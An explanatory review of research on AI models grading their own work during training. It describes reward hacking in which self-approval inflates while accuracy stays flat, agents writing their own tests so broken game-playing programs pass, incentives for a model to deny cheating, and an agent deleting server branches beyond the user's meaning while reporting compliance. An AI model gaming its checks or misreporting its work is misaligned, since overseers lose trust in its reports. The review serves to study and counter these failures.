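In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which train on their own evaluations of their responses so that people don't have to label every one. That year, Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise its work in response to scores from a judge built on the same model, and found that the scores could rise without the work getting better.

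Training a model on its own grades can work. Zhou cites a 2025 experiment by Simonds and colleagues in which a model improved by learning from rewards it assigned itself. To tell real improvement from inflated scores, researchers need a reference measure that isn't used in training.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) lists evaluations of AI judges with the reference each one used. Two of them follow a model's judgments of its own work through training. The survey calls them "self-play judge hacking", which is Zhou's main experiment, and "Self-Verifier Capture", which involves image generators.

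### Mathematics with a hidden answer key

Zhou's main experiment used school mathematics problems. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model graded the answers without seeing an answer key.
3. When it had accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training made the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

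Zhou then compared the model's answers to 1,319 other questions with the correct ones, which never appeared in the training or in any prompt. Zhou also suppressed the model's reasoning while it answered, so errors would be common enough to study.

Before training, Qwen3-4B approved 71.6% of its own answers, but only 20.9% were right. The gap was wider after the first round, and at the end of the main experiment the model approved 93.8% of its answers while 20.2% were right. In a longer run of five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

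Let a be the share of answers that are right, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

approval rate − a = (1 − a)·w − a·r.

Before training, w was 65.1% and r about 3.6%, which gives a gap of about 51 points. Since w can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a model that is usually right can't inflate its grades by much. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was only 8.6 to 12.5 points. But developers most need training on tasks that the model often fails, where this limit allows a large gap.

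Two further tests help identify the cause. In the first, Zhou used the original judge, with its weights frozen, to grade wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. In the second, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The judge's approval stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about 3 points.

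Other models also accepted the new errors. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, and Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. When Zhou used that joint approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that was not used in the training went from accepting 56% to 85%. A judge from another developer may catch errors that a copy of the agent misses, but it gives much less protection when training produces errors that judges in general accept.

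When Gemma-3-12B was both the model in training and the judge, approval inflated by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### When training changes the judge

A model that grades itself with the same weights that are being trained can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient grader. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) separated this effect from producing more convincing errors. They used image generators that can also answer questions about images. The reward was how strongly the model answered "yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt.

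One version used the model's current weights for grading, and the other used a frozen copy from before training. The reference measures were the average score from three independent image scorers and the results on two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, which test how well images match their prompts. None of these measures was used as a reward in this part of the study.

By step 2,000, the self-assigned reward had risen in both versions, but image quality had fallen. GenEval scores dropped by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images were still coherent and varied but matched their prompts less closely. In one example, a white truck had become a van.

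To test whether the judge had got worse, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts before training, each with a good image and a bad one. The frozen judge ranked the images with an AUROC of 0.81 throughout training, while the shared judge's AUROC fell to 0.63. The training method treated each reward as a fixed number when it updated the weights, so the model had no direct incentive to grade leniently. The shared judge got worse as a side effect of training the generator, which changed the weights they both used.

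The rank correlation between the frozen judge and the outside scorers fell gradually from 0.76 to 0.18, and the median across runs declined at every checkpoint. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly. The correlation recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth.

They also tried two arrangements between fully shared and fully frozen:

| Weights the judge used | Loss of AUROC | Change in outside scorers' rating |
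|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| A slow-moving average of recent weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Current weights for 250 steps, then frozen | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | 0 | −0.58 |

Freezing the judge protects its ability to rank old examples, but about half of the damage to the images remains.

A language model can fail in the same way. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points". The model checked each of its own responses against a list of requirements, and its reward was based on the share it judged satisfied. On IFEval, a benchmark that software can score by fixed rules, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge comes to approve almost every item.

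In a separate test, a frozen copy of the starting model did the grading. After 200 steps, the result was 73.8%, so training with this judge neither helped nor hurt. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger judge, raised the result to 84.0% with the same checklists.

### What keeps the grades anchored

One remedy that needs no outside information is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. When Zhou did this on the 128-question subset, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer, without requiring it to commit to one first, left the share at 71.9%. In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only a match. When Zhou used this verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This stopped the inflation but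 didn't raise the model's accuracy.

With this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the answering model, whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed. The remedy works less well when the judge can't do the task. On the programming problems, it cut the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points but raised the smallest judge's gap from 58.8 to 63.7. It may also fail when the same misconception leads to both answers. In Jin and colleagues' medical tests, models that solved a question again often repeated their error.

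An agent's command also has no single correct version to compare it with. In the branch example, a judge could list the branches the user meant before reading the deletion command, then check whether the command deletes any that are not on the list. Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future work.

The other remedies add some information from outside the model. Chen and Pan froze the judge after 250 steps and had the three outside scorers grade about one image in 16. They chose mainly images that the model's current weights rated more highly than the frozen judge did. GenEval results are on a scale from 0 to 1:

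| Source of the reward | GenEval |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.495 |
| Frozen judge only | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge, with outside scores for about 1 image in 16 | 0.602 |
| The three outside scorers, every image | 0.515 |
| A separate model that judged prompt matching, every image | 0.560 |

The best version also gave the frozen judge each image with several levels of noise added, which accounts for part of its gain. A simpler version with the same share of outside scores reached 0.544. More outside grading didn't always help. Using the three scorers for every image raised those scorers' ratings the most but raised GenEval by only 2 points, probably because the scorers also reward qualities other than matching the prompt. An outside judge is still an imperfect measure that training can exploit.

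A better judge can postpone the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training against GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges in 76% to 82% of cases, and against GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed in 92%. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. The model trained against it peaked at step 200, whereas the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint. Jiang cites an experiment with computer-use agents in which a fixed judge that read the screen stayed accurate on the agent trained against it.

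Dash and colleagues kept the judge and the model together but also trained the judge on labelled examples and penalised "yes" verdicts on items in responses that had failed the checklist. After 100 steps, their best version reached 77.0% on IFEval, up from 73.9%. These changes prevented the collapse, but the gain was much smaller than with the larger outside judge.

### When the agent writes its own tests

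An agent can exploit its own grading even if its weights never change. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could rewrite both the program and its tests. On Pong, six of the seven models ended with −21, the worst possible score, while their programs scored between 83% and 100% on the agents' own tests. The agents may not have cheated deliberately, since a program and its tests can share a mistake.

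Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. It ran the new program and the current one on games that the agent never saw, and kept the current one if the new one was clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the software had accepted its change. In another condition, it also saw the audit's scores. These are average final scores on Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5:

| Agent | No audit | Audit, verdict only | Audit, scores shown |
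|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

No agent did better with the scores than with the verdict alone, although each average comes from only three runs and some vary widely. Guo and colleagues withheld the scores to stop them from becoming a new target. Ten accept-or-reject verdicts carry at most ten bits, so the agent has little information for fitting its program to the audit.

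Rejecting bad changes explains at most part of the benefit. When changes were kept or rejected based on the agent's own tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2, about the same as with no audit. Gemini-3-Flash improved to 13.4, but that was less than half its score with the hidden audit.

### Training a model to verify its own work

Training can also reward self-verification directly as a skill. The model judges its own work, and the software rewards it when the judgment is correct. The verdict doesn't determine the reward for the work itself, so the model can't raise that reward by approving more.

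Suppose a model judges 100 of its own answers, 30 of which are right. If it earns a point for every "yes" verdict, saying "yes" to every answer earns 100 points. If software instead awards a point for each verdict that matches an answer key, the same strategy earns only 30. The strategy becomes more rewarding as the model improves, because with 90 right answers it earns 90 points. Developers can prevent this by training the judge on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

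*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to solve problems for a number of steps, then to judge the answers it has just produced, and repeats the cycle. Each task has its own reward. Because the answers are recent, the model practises judging the kinds of errors it currently makes.

Developers have also used self-verification in training large agents. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained for tasks such as search, coding and tool use. As an additional training task, the model verified its own runs, with safeguards against shortcuts. According to the report, this task sped up convergence, so the model needed less training to reach a given level.

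Better task performance doesn't improve every kind of judgment. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examines a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, with rewards that software could check. The model became better at judging final answers as its ability improved. But training on all five areas together severely weakened its judgment of the reasoning behind an answer, while training on multi-turn agent tasks improved that judgment.

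This matters for gates, which must judge a run before it has a final result. A developer who tests a newly trained model only on recognising correct answers could miss a decline in its ability to spot a bad step partway through a run.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried a form of self-report it calls a confession, in which the model gives its answer and then reports whether it complied with its instructions. Training rewards the report for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer.

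The separation matters because a model that loses reward by admitting a fault has an incentive to hide it. Suppose an agent cheats on a task and earns 1 point because the grader doesn't notice. Honestly reporting the cheating earns another point. A second grader catches a false report with probability q, so lying earns 1 − q on average.

| | Agent admits cheating | Agent denies cheating |
|---|---|---|
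| Admission cancels the reward for the answer | 1 | 2 − q |
| Rewards are separate | 2 | 2 − q |

If admission cancels the reward for the answer, a model earns more by lying unless the second grader catches every lie. Rewarding the report separately makes honesty earn more as long as that grader catches some lies. These rewards are simplified, but they show why an imperfect grader might be enough to train honest reports.

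The separate reward doesn't discourage cheating. In this example, an agent that fails without cheating and says so earns 1 point, while one that cheats and admits it earns 2. Confessions are therefore mainly a way to detect faults, and developers could use them to decide which runs people should inspect. If developers also used confessions to reduce the reward for the answers, they would bring back the incentive to lie.

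The grader of the reports can be flawed, so training could teach the model to write reports that only look honest. Even an honest report can't reveal a fault that the model doesn't recognise. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete "old branches", meaning only the local ones. If the agent thinks the request includes branches on the server, it can delete those too and then honestly report that it followed the user's instructions.
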